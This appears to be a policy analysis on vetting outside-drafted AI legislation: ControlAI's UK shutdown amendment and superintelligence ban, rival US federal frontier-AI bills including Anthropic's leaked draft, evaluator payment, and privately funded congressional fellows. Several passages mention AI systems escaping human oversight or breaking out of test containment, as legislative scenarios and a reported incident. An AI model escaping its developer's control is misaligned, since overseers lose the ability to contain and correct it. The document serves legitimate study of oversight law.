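British MPs can propose a change to a government bill without introducing a bill of their own. On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), a shutdown amendment to a bill on cyber security. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, according to lgonza and a co-author. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the group as working with Sobel to propose it.

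*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. Data centres would need the equipment to carry out such an order and would have to practise doing so. Operators could challenge some enforcement measures in the High Court.

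ControlAI also says that the amendment defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in law, but this overstates what the clause does. Superintelligence isn't in the clause's list of defined terms. The word appears near the end, where the clause would require regular government reports on the possible causes of AI emergencies. Those reports would have to consider systems that can escape human oversight and compromise national security, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". No power or penalty in the clause depends on whether a system fits that description. An aide who relied on the group's summary could have told a minister something the text didn't support.

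The parliamentary page lists 11 supporting MPs under the heading "Sponsors": seven Labour members, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. It doesn't mention ControlAI, although in California the same heading would have identified the outside group. ControlAI's part in the text is known from the group's own publicity.

MPs debated the cyber security bill on 16 June, with NC12 among the proposals before them, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They voted down three other proposals but did not vote on NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then passed the Commons without a vote. Members of the House of Lords proposed their own AI amendments. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes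 one from Baroness Kidron on whether the bill's rules for digital services extend to chatbots. The minister and the Lords Constitution Committee were still exchanging letters about the bill at the end of October.

### Sobel's superintelligence bill

The origin of Sobel's next proposal is much clearer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, for sympathetic lawmakers to introduce. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Legislators considering whether to support the bill could easily find out who wrote it, because Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported both ControlAI's authorship and Sobel's role, and an endorsement by Stephen Fry on ControlAI's website calls the text "ControlAI's Bill".

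ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would ban superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike SB 1047, the draft sets no computing threshold for the ban. Individuals who intentionally or recklessly develop such a system could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

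The draft also restricts what it calls precursors. Ministers would monitor companies that supply computing power, and would make rules to stop AI systems from getting better at cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. Using AI to do AI research with substantial autonomy would be a crime in itself.

This makes the ban much broader than its title suggests. Trying to make an AI system materially better at one of the listed skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good motives are no defence for someone charged with doing so intentionally. A British security firm that trained an AI system to break into networks, so that its clients could find their weak points, might therefore risk the bill's heaviest penalties. ControlAI would presumably reply that a ban is useless if it applies only once someone has built the system. That is a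 serious argument, but a legislator who favours the ban still has to decide whether to accept these consequences.

The draft also has plain mistakes. Section 20 sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection is about a minister's duty to review an assessment, and the offence is in section 13(9). Section 18 refers to section 14(1), although section 14 has no numbered subsections. Such mistakes are a reason for an office to read a supplied draft closely, even when a specialist has worked on it, though parliamentary lawyers could correct them quickly.

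Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new bill. Few bills that start this way become law, because they get little debating time without government support. The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

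Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and that ControlAI published the letter. The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier statement, which asked only for binding regulation. It doesn't show that the signatories had studied the bill's treatment of precursors or agreed with its penalties.

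Stan reported on 15 September that the government had not changed its position in response to the letter. The Commons set the bill's second reading, normally its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays, bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually wait behind bills from MPs who won priority in an annual ballot, and many are never debated.

Parliament does not require an MP to print an outside drafter's name on a bill, but members can acknowledge help when they speak. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath did so on 29 January 2026, when he opened the Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" (Hansard, 2026). Other peers could learn from this one sentence whom to ask about his argument, but not whether the support consisted of research, a briefing or the speech itself.

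## Judging a draft that someone else wrote

A legislator who accepts a finished draft still has to decide whether it would make good law. American state legislators have long faced this problem, because groups send the same model bill to many states. Researchers can find the copies with software that compares texts.

### What studies of copied bills found

The largest count comes from *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, which USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published in 2019. Reporters used software to look for wording that nearly a million state bills shared with known model bills. They found that legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely, about 1 percent of those examined. These bills were introduced over eight years, and more than 2,100 became law. The true share of copied bills is probably higher, since the software would miss reworded bills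 and any whose model the reporters didn't have.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez matched model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council to state legislation. Legislators who were conservative, junior, or short of time and staff relied more on the model bills. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Jansa, Hansen and Gray measured the overlap in wording between states' laws on the same subject, and found that legislatures with fewer resources borrowed more.

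Both results fit the theory of legislative subsidy, but they provide little evidence about large legislatures. If a group writes a bill for California alone, as the sponsors of SB 1047 may have done, the software has no earlier text to match.

Matching text also doesn't measure quality. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, which legal experts drafted to give businesses the same rules everywhere. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* also describes an "Asbestos Transparency Act" that, despite its title, made it harder for people exposed to asbestos to win compensation. Software would flag both as copies. It would also treat two versions of a bill as almost identical if only two important words differed, such as the date that the Senate committee's staff caught in SB 1047.

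Occasionally a copied text shows that nobody checked it. In 2011, Florida representative Rachel Burgin introduced a resolution on corporate taxes that still contained the American Legislative Exchange Council's mission statement. She withdrew the resolution and introduced a version without the statement.

Shared wording is also weak evidence of who organised a campaign. Hyperdimensional's *California Hold My Beer*, a critique of a Texas AI bill from 2024, describes the bill as part of a multi-state effort led by the Future of Privacy Forum. Similar passages in several states' bills would show that their drafters had a common source, but not whether the forum wrote that source, hosted the legislators' discussions or did neither.

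To judge quality, someone has to read the bill. In autumn 2026, congressional offices had several competing AI proposals to read.

### The proposals before Congress

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. The sponsors want to protect Americans from catastrophe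 and spare companies a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the bill's terms, which Reuters got from aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks.

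On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum demands. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Future of Life Institute. They argued that recent incidents and whistleblowers' accounts had shown that companies can't be trusted to set their own safety rules.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act and strongly prefers the latter.

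| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Advocacy groups' letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | No agency sets standards for evaluators or for a safe model | Evaluators face standards or licensing | Developers have a legal duty to design against catastrophe | Government, through binding rules |
| Who checks models | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Independent auditors | In dispute; Klobuchar wants government experts involved | Independent auditors; payment not addressed |
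| Blocking a model | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Does not stop states from suspending a model | Government blocks; the company can then go to court | No specific power requested |
| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Overrides frontier-safety laws, but not child-safety laws | Overrides state AI laws | States may go further than Congress |

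Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a fifth approach, a federal programme to assess AI systems. They told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### Trying the definitions on real systems

An office can begin checking a draft by listing a dozen real companies and AI systems, including some awkward cases, and asking which of them the draft covers.

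In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in California's SB 53. The rules would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts four companies that meet these tests, including Anthropic, and perhaps Meta as a fifth.

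A start-up with no sales and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt, however capable its model. A car maker that trained one enormous model for its own use would also be exempt, unless it spent over $1 billion on AI research. The House draft uses a developer's revenue from all sources, so the same car maker would count as a large developer if its model was big enough. Neither result is absurd, but a legislator should know about both before a journalist asks.

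The critical word in Anthropic's October draft is "imminent". A court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. If a company sold a model like that to the public without safeguards, cyberattacks using it could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage. Proving that an attack was imminent would be much harder, because nobody could tell the court who would attack or when. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus would pose the same problem, since the work might take months.

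### How much the superintelligence ban would cover

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, needs the same test. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) describes its target as AI that exceeds human capabilities. Taken literally, that description fits a chess program, so a workable ban has to specify which abilities count and how many a system must have. The Act would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

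In November, the libertarian magazine Reason charged that the Act would criminalise today's AI. This objection is serious because the list of precursors, meant to give early warning of superintelligence, may well describe products already on sale. Staff can check by looking for a current system that has each trait. Finding software vulnerabilities on a large scale and automating parts of AI research deserve particular attention, because Anthropic describes both abilities as already present.

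Supporters can reply, as with the British ban, that the law has to apply early. The office still needs to know which existing products would become illegal and what would happen to their users. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That doesn't directly answer Reason, and it would also need testing, because programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code and the text would have to separate that work from what it forbids.

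There is no good public evidence that an outside group helped write the Act. It combines a ban with restrictions on precursors, as does ControlAI's British bill, which Sobel had introduced 15 days earlier, but drafters with the same fear could arrive at that structure independently.

### Following one case to the enforcer

A list of powers can hide how hard they are to use, so it helps to follow an imaginary emergency through the draft. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can break out of its test environment. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has 72 hours to inform the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. Commerce then has to petition a federal court, because it can't order the developer to stop. As Hashim points out, it also has to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings.

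The judge then decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft also bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, so nobody else in government could suspend one if Commerce chose not to.

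The Senate negotiators' draft reverses the order, so the government blocks the model first and the company can then challenge the decision in court. The difference matters most while the court is deciding.

Suppose, for illustration, that the case takes a month, that a month's suspension costs the developer and its customers $100 million, and that the model might cause $1 billion in damage during that time. If the chance of damage is one in five, leaving the model in use has an expected cost of $200 million, so suspending it first is cheaper. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected cost is $50 million, so suspending it is more expensive. This calculation leaves out deaths and the chance that officials would suspend a model to punish a company they disliked.

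Anthropic had a practical reason to worry about that kind of abuse, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from the executive branch. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a more general reason in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that halting a model is a substantial power that needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Self-interest and principle would both favor the clause, so we can't tell from the clause alone which of them produced it.

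Cimino compared the procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. The comparison is partly sound, because under American workplace safety law the labour secretary asks a federal court to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. But the government employs its own workplace inspectors, whereas Mowshowitz expects that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator picked by the developer would often be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

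### Tracing the numbers

Cimino said, correctly, that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came directly from California law. But that law, SB 53, uses the figures to define the catastrophic risks that a company has to plan for and write about. In Anthropic's draft, they help determine when the government can stop a model. A figure that is reasonable for requiring a plan may be too high for an emergency power, since the government could not stop a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people.

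The qualifying words changed as well. California's definition and the June House draft both cover a "foreseeable and material" risk. Anthropic's draft has the same numbers but requires the risk to be imminent, a much stricter test that anyone checking only the numbers would miss.

The figure of 50 has no obvious scientific basis either. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Mowshowitz, who thinks the thresholds are too high, calls them a compromise between people who fear the risks and an industry that wants fewer rules. Compromise is a normal way to choose a number, but the office should describe a number chosen that way as a political choice. Cimino has accepted that it is probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

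### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's draft lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This avoids a new cost to taxpayers and resembles how companies pay their financial auditors. But the arrangement leaves a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report this year may not get the contract next year. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who predicts that auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Evaluators could certify themselves, so no licensing body would stop them from competing this way.

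An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Bullock's concern. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied factories that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring emissions is also simpler than judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

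A central fund would be easy to add to any of the federal proposals. Developers could pay a fixed levy into it, and an agency could assign the evaluators. In their letter, the advocacy groups demand independent audits but don't specify how to fund them or assign evaluators, so an office that agreed with the letter would still have to write that clause.

### Looking for what is missing

Omissions are hard to spot by reading a draft on its own. Staff can find them by comparing the draft with rival bills and with earlier proposals from the group that supplied it.

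This comparison doesn't always favour the stricter bill. Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that does AI research. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who had helped release the House draft in June, saw a similar gap by August. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted to add wording on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

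Comparing Anthropic's draft with its earlier statements shows the draft's largest gap. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic argued that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changes. In its June framework, it called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. According to Hashim, the October draft never lets Commerce set those standards or decide what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules.

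Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. That may explain some of the omissions, but probably not the lack of standards for evaluators, which had been in the framework since June.

Comparing the texts also helps to assess a common accusation against Anthropic, that it wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would say this about the company's June proposals. The framework's thresholds count against the accusation, since they would put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals and exempt small competitors. The October draft better supports a different suspicion, that Anthropic wanted to limit what regulators could do to it.

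### What happens to state laws

Preemption needs a lawyer's reading because supporters and opponents describe the same clause so differently. Trahan's office said in a document that frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call notes that the House draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Either way, states would lose the freedom to set stricter rules on developing models until the clause expired after three years.

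Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum. His group had been running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Among the signatories of the September letter, Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, and Alex Bores had introduced the RAISE Act. They would naturally resist losing laws they had worked for, but their argument that Congress shouldn't trade strong state protections for weaker federal ones doesn't depend on who wrote those laws.

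Anthropic's stated position is close to theirs. In its June framework, it opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals, and Cimino wrote that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The clause in the October draft was broader and would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this probably made a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Cimino conceded that the wording was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

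Cimino also gave a political reason for including preemption: some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation. Solender reports opposition from House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump, who dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. An office may decide to accept overriding state laws in exchange for a federal one, but it can judge that trade only if a lawyer has listed the state provisions that would disappear.

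### Letting opponents and independent lawyers read the text

Outsiders found most of these problems within days. Politico published Anthropic's draft on a Friday, Hashim had collected detailed objections by the following Monday, and Stanciuc reported the promised rewrite on Tuesday. An office that had received the draft in confidence could have asked Anthropic for permission to show it to Encode, LawAI and a critic of regulation, and heard much the same objections before the leak.

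Asking opponents to mark up the text works better than asking for their opinion. A critic who rewrites a clause has to show what they would accept, and staff can check whether the new wording solves the problem. The office should ask both people who find the bill too weak and people who find it too strict, and record who asked for each change.

Only some people could comment on the Senate bill. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, but Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving staff feedback. Newsquawk later relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If so, a dispute with one company delayed a bill that the public couldn't read. The House sponsors instead published their draft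 and invited anyone to comment.

Congressional staff can get an independent reading of a draft from Congress's own lawyers. The offices of legislative counsel in each chamber can correct the drafting, and lawyers at the Congressional Research Service can explain how the bill would interact with existing law. Staff get the most from both by asking narrow questions, such as which sections of SB 53 would remain in force, or whether a judge could block a model before a full hearing.

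AI can make a first reading of a long bill much quicker. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes how one person went through all 269 pages of the House draft in about a week with Fable, an Anthropic model, and judged the draft the best-written federal AI bill so far. A small office could use AI the same way to find definitions and cross-references, if someone checks the results against the text. For Anthropic's own draft, the office should also use another company's model, since an Anthropic model would not give an independent second opinion.

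An office shouldn't assume that the supplier has read its own draft carefully. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 7 December that he had not read the legislative text his team produced. He also said that some congressional offices had requested the text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to.

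## Privately funded fellows in legislative offices

An office that receives a long technical draft needs someone who can understand it, and one way to get that person is to host a privately funded fellow. Unlike lobbyists, fellows take instructions from the office's senior staff. They can also work on a draft before outsiders see it. This makes them more useful than a visiting adviser, but it also makes it more important to know who chose them and who pays them.

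### How a fellowship works

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the Horizon Institute for Public Service's announcement of its 2027 fellowship terms. Applicants answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test. They need to know their technical subject but don't need policy experience. From January to March, successful applicants train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and how to write memos. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy.

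In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews, but each office decides whether to make an offer. Nearly every fellow finds a place. The job usually starts in the summer and lasts 12 months, with the possibility of a second term. Horizon pays a fellow a base salary of $130,000, or at least $190,000 for the new grade of senior fellow, plus $17,000 towards benefits. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. The host directs and supervises all of a fellow's work.

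One fellow increases the average House member's Washington staff by about an eighth. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government.

TechCongress, a nonprofit founded by a former House aide, places its fellows only in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 2026 class, working on subjects that include AI, data privacy, export controls and energy. The programme is in its 11th year and has placed 140 people, according to Roll Call. By mid-2025, congressional offices had hired 30 of the first 123, about a quarter, as full-time staff, TechCongress reports. That share isn't comparable with Horizon's 90 percent, which includes jobs outside Congress.

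Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, modelled it on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings health professionals to Congress for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run congressional fellowships since 1973, and scientific societies pay many of the fellows. The US Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) now lists Horizon alongside the Geological Society of America and a programme on health and ageing.

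Some of these programmes have financial ties. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. An office that wants fellows with different backers would therefore need to ask each programme about its donors.

### Who pays for Horizon

The fellowship began as a project of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch. Horizon became a separate nonprofit in 2022 and took in $11,937,990 that year, according to the tax filings reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists two grants, from the couple's foundation Good Ventures and from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, that total exactly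 that amount. Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, but the match strongly suggests that all of Horizon's first-year money came from Moskovitz and Tuna's network.

Later donations are harder to trace. Grantable lists $11.5 million in grants to Horizon for 2024, of which $10.9 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds and don't name the original donors in their public tax filings, so the $10.9 million could have come from dozens of people or mostly from one.

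Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it also refuses donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Outsiders can't check that without knowing who the donors are. But Horizon can afford to turn money down, because at the end of 2024 it held nearly $20 million, almost four times what it spent that year.

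### What Politico found in 2023

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's chief allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

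Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to applicants who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained the sentence about shared interests.

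The article suggested from these facts that the network was shifting Congress's attention from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the risk of human extinction. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, to which the funder had financial and personal ties.

The reporting doesn't show that a fellow changed a senator's position or wrote a licensing clause. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biosecurity, and the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. OpenAI's chief executive had called for licensing, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it. Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the first fellows started,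 so at least one of these senators wanted an AI specialist because he was already interested in AI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation that might benefit their backers. He described the programme as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursues no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risk and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and denied any financial motive.

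Under Stretton's rule, a fellow paid by a health foundation could not work on health care, and a geological society's fellow might have to avoid mining. Offices want fellows for their expertise in a subject, and the people who pay for specialists usually care about that subject too. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made an easier demand: "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

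### Fellows funded by technology companies

Politico reported in December 2023 that AAAS had placed six AI specialists in Senate offices as fellows, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Heinrich and Rounds hosted fellows from both AAAS and Horizon.

| | Horizon's fellows | AAAS's AI fellows, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original funder | Open Philanthropy | AI and chip companies, among others |
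| Funder's interest | Reducing catastrophic risk, with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic | Profits that AI law could raise or lower |
| Who runs the programme | A nonprofit the funder helped create | A scientific society much older than the funders' interest in AI |
| Who directs the daily work | The host office | The host office |
| Published proof that a funder instructed a fellow | None | None |

Stretton's rule would exclude both groups from work on AI bills. The companies have the clearer financial conflict, since a licensing rule or an audit requirement would directly change their costs. Open Philanthropy was more closely tied to its programme, because it incubated the fellowship and paid for the first class. If an office accepts one group because a respected nonprofit stands between the funder and the fellow, it has to accept the same argument for the other.

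### What the rules of Congress allow

Members of Congress may not run their offices on private donations. House Rule 24 and Senate Rule 38 forbid unofficial office accounts, so a foundation can't give a senator money to hire an AI adviser, but both chambers make an exception for privately funded fellows.

The House treats fellowships as education. Its ethics guidance says that an office should not give fellows work that benefits their sponsoring organisation, apart from what the fellows learn. This guidance is easier to apply when the sponsor is a company than when it is a philanthropist. A tax break would plainly benefit a company, but it is much less clear whether a safety law benefits a philanthropist who wants it for the public's sake.

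The Senate relies more on disclosure. Under Senate Rule 41, outsiders who work full-time in an office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, as an employee would. If somebody other than the government pays a person for more than four weeks' work, the supervisor must report the source and rate of pay to the Senate ethics committee and update the report every quarter. For a Horizon fellow, the source is Horizon, and the rule doesn't require Horizon to say who gave it the money.

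The Senate's conflict-of-interest rules, which fellows agree in writing to follow, mainly concern personal gain. They would prohibit a fellow from promoting a bill to raise the value of their own shares, but not from promoting one because they sincerely share a funder's opinion. Placements in members' own offices fall under the rules of each chamber. Politico gave the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as their legal basis, but that Act covers loans of staff to executive agencies and a few bodies such as the Library of Congress, not to members' offices.

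Congress tracks some smaller gifts more closely than it tracks privately funded fellows. In March 2026 the House Committee on Ethics (2026) approved one House aide's three-day trip to Cambridge, Massachusetts, sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Sloan Foundation. The aide, the member and the sponsors all had to sign or file disclosures within 15 days of the aide's return. The House has no comparable public form for each fellow, though a fellow may spend a year in an office on private money.

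### A secretariat for British parliamentarians

British MPs and peers often get similar help through all-party parliamentary groups, informal groups of members interested in a subject. These groups cannot pass laws, and Parliament gives them no staff. An outside body often supplies the secretariat, which finds speakers, organises meetings and drafts reports.

The group for Future Generations is an example close to AI safety. Cambridge students helped set it up in 2017 with the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival and supported the secretariat. The group's staff later counted a House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, which reported in 2021, among the group's successes. It is hard to say how much credit they deserve, because Martin Rees, a peer who co-founded the centre, had been warning about such risks long before the group existed.

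A secretariat, unlike a fellow, has no single boss. An aide can tell a fellow to drop a subject, but a dozen busy parliamentarians seldom supervise the person who plans their meetings. The secretariat may therefore have more say over which subjects come up, even if members form their own opinions about them.

The Commons tightened its rules for all-party parliamentary groups in October 2023. A group now needs at least 20 members and may have no more than four officers, at least two of them MPs. No MP may be an officer of more than six groups, a limit meant to stop members from lending their names to groups they don't oversee. Foreign governments may not provide or fund a secretariat. Groups must name any outside secretariat in a public register and declare benefits worth more than £1,500 a year from one source. It is easier to see who is helping under these rules than under the American ones,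 but the register doesn't show whether an MP or the secretariat chose a meeting's topic.

### The programmes since 2023

Horizon has kept growing despite the criticism. In mid-2025 it described its network as more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to *Horizon Fellowship 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2025). A year later it put the number at more than 100.

By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and many favour limits on chip sales to China. The Examiner pointed to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow and in August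 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy advanced chips ahead of foreign ones.

Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Even if the fellow did, Banks was already known for wanting a harder line on China, and national-security conservatives support export controls for their own reasons. The Examiner also quotes a person close to Horizon who said the fellows disagreed about export controls, and notes that some have publicly criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI.

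Hosting such a fellow has since become more awkward for Republicans. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom".

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, is directly recruiting an AI fellow for his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is ...*. Irwin found no other House member who had directly recruited someone to work only on AI. Moran had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents when his office began looking for a specialist.

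### Instruction and selection

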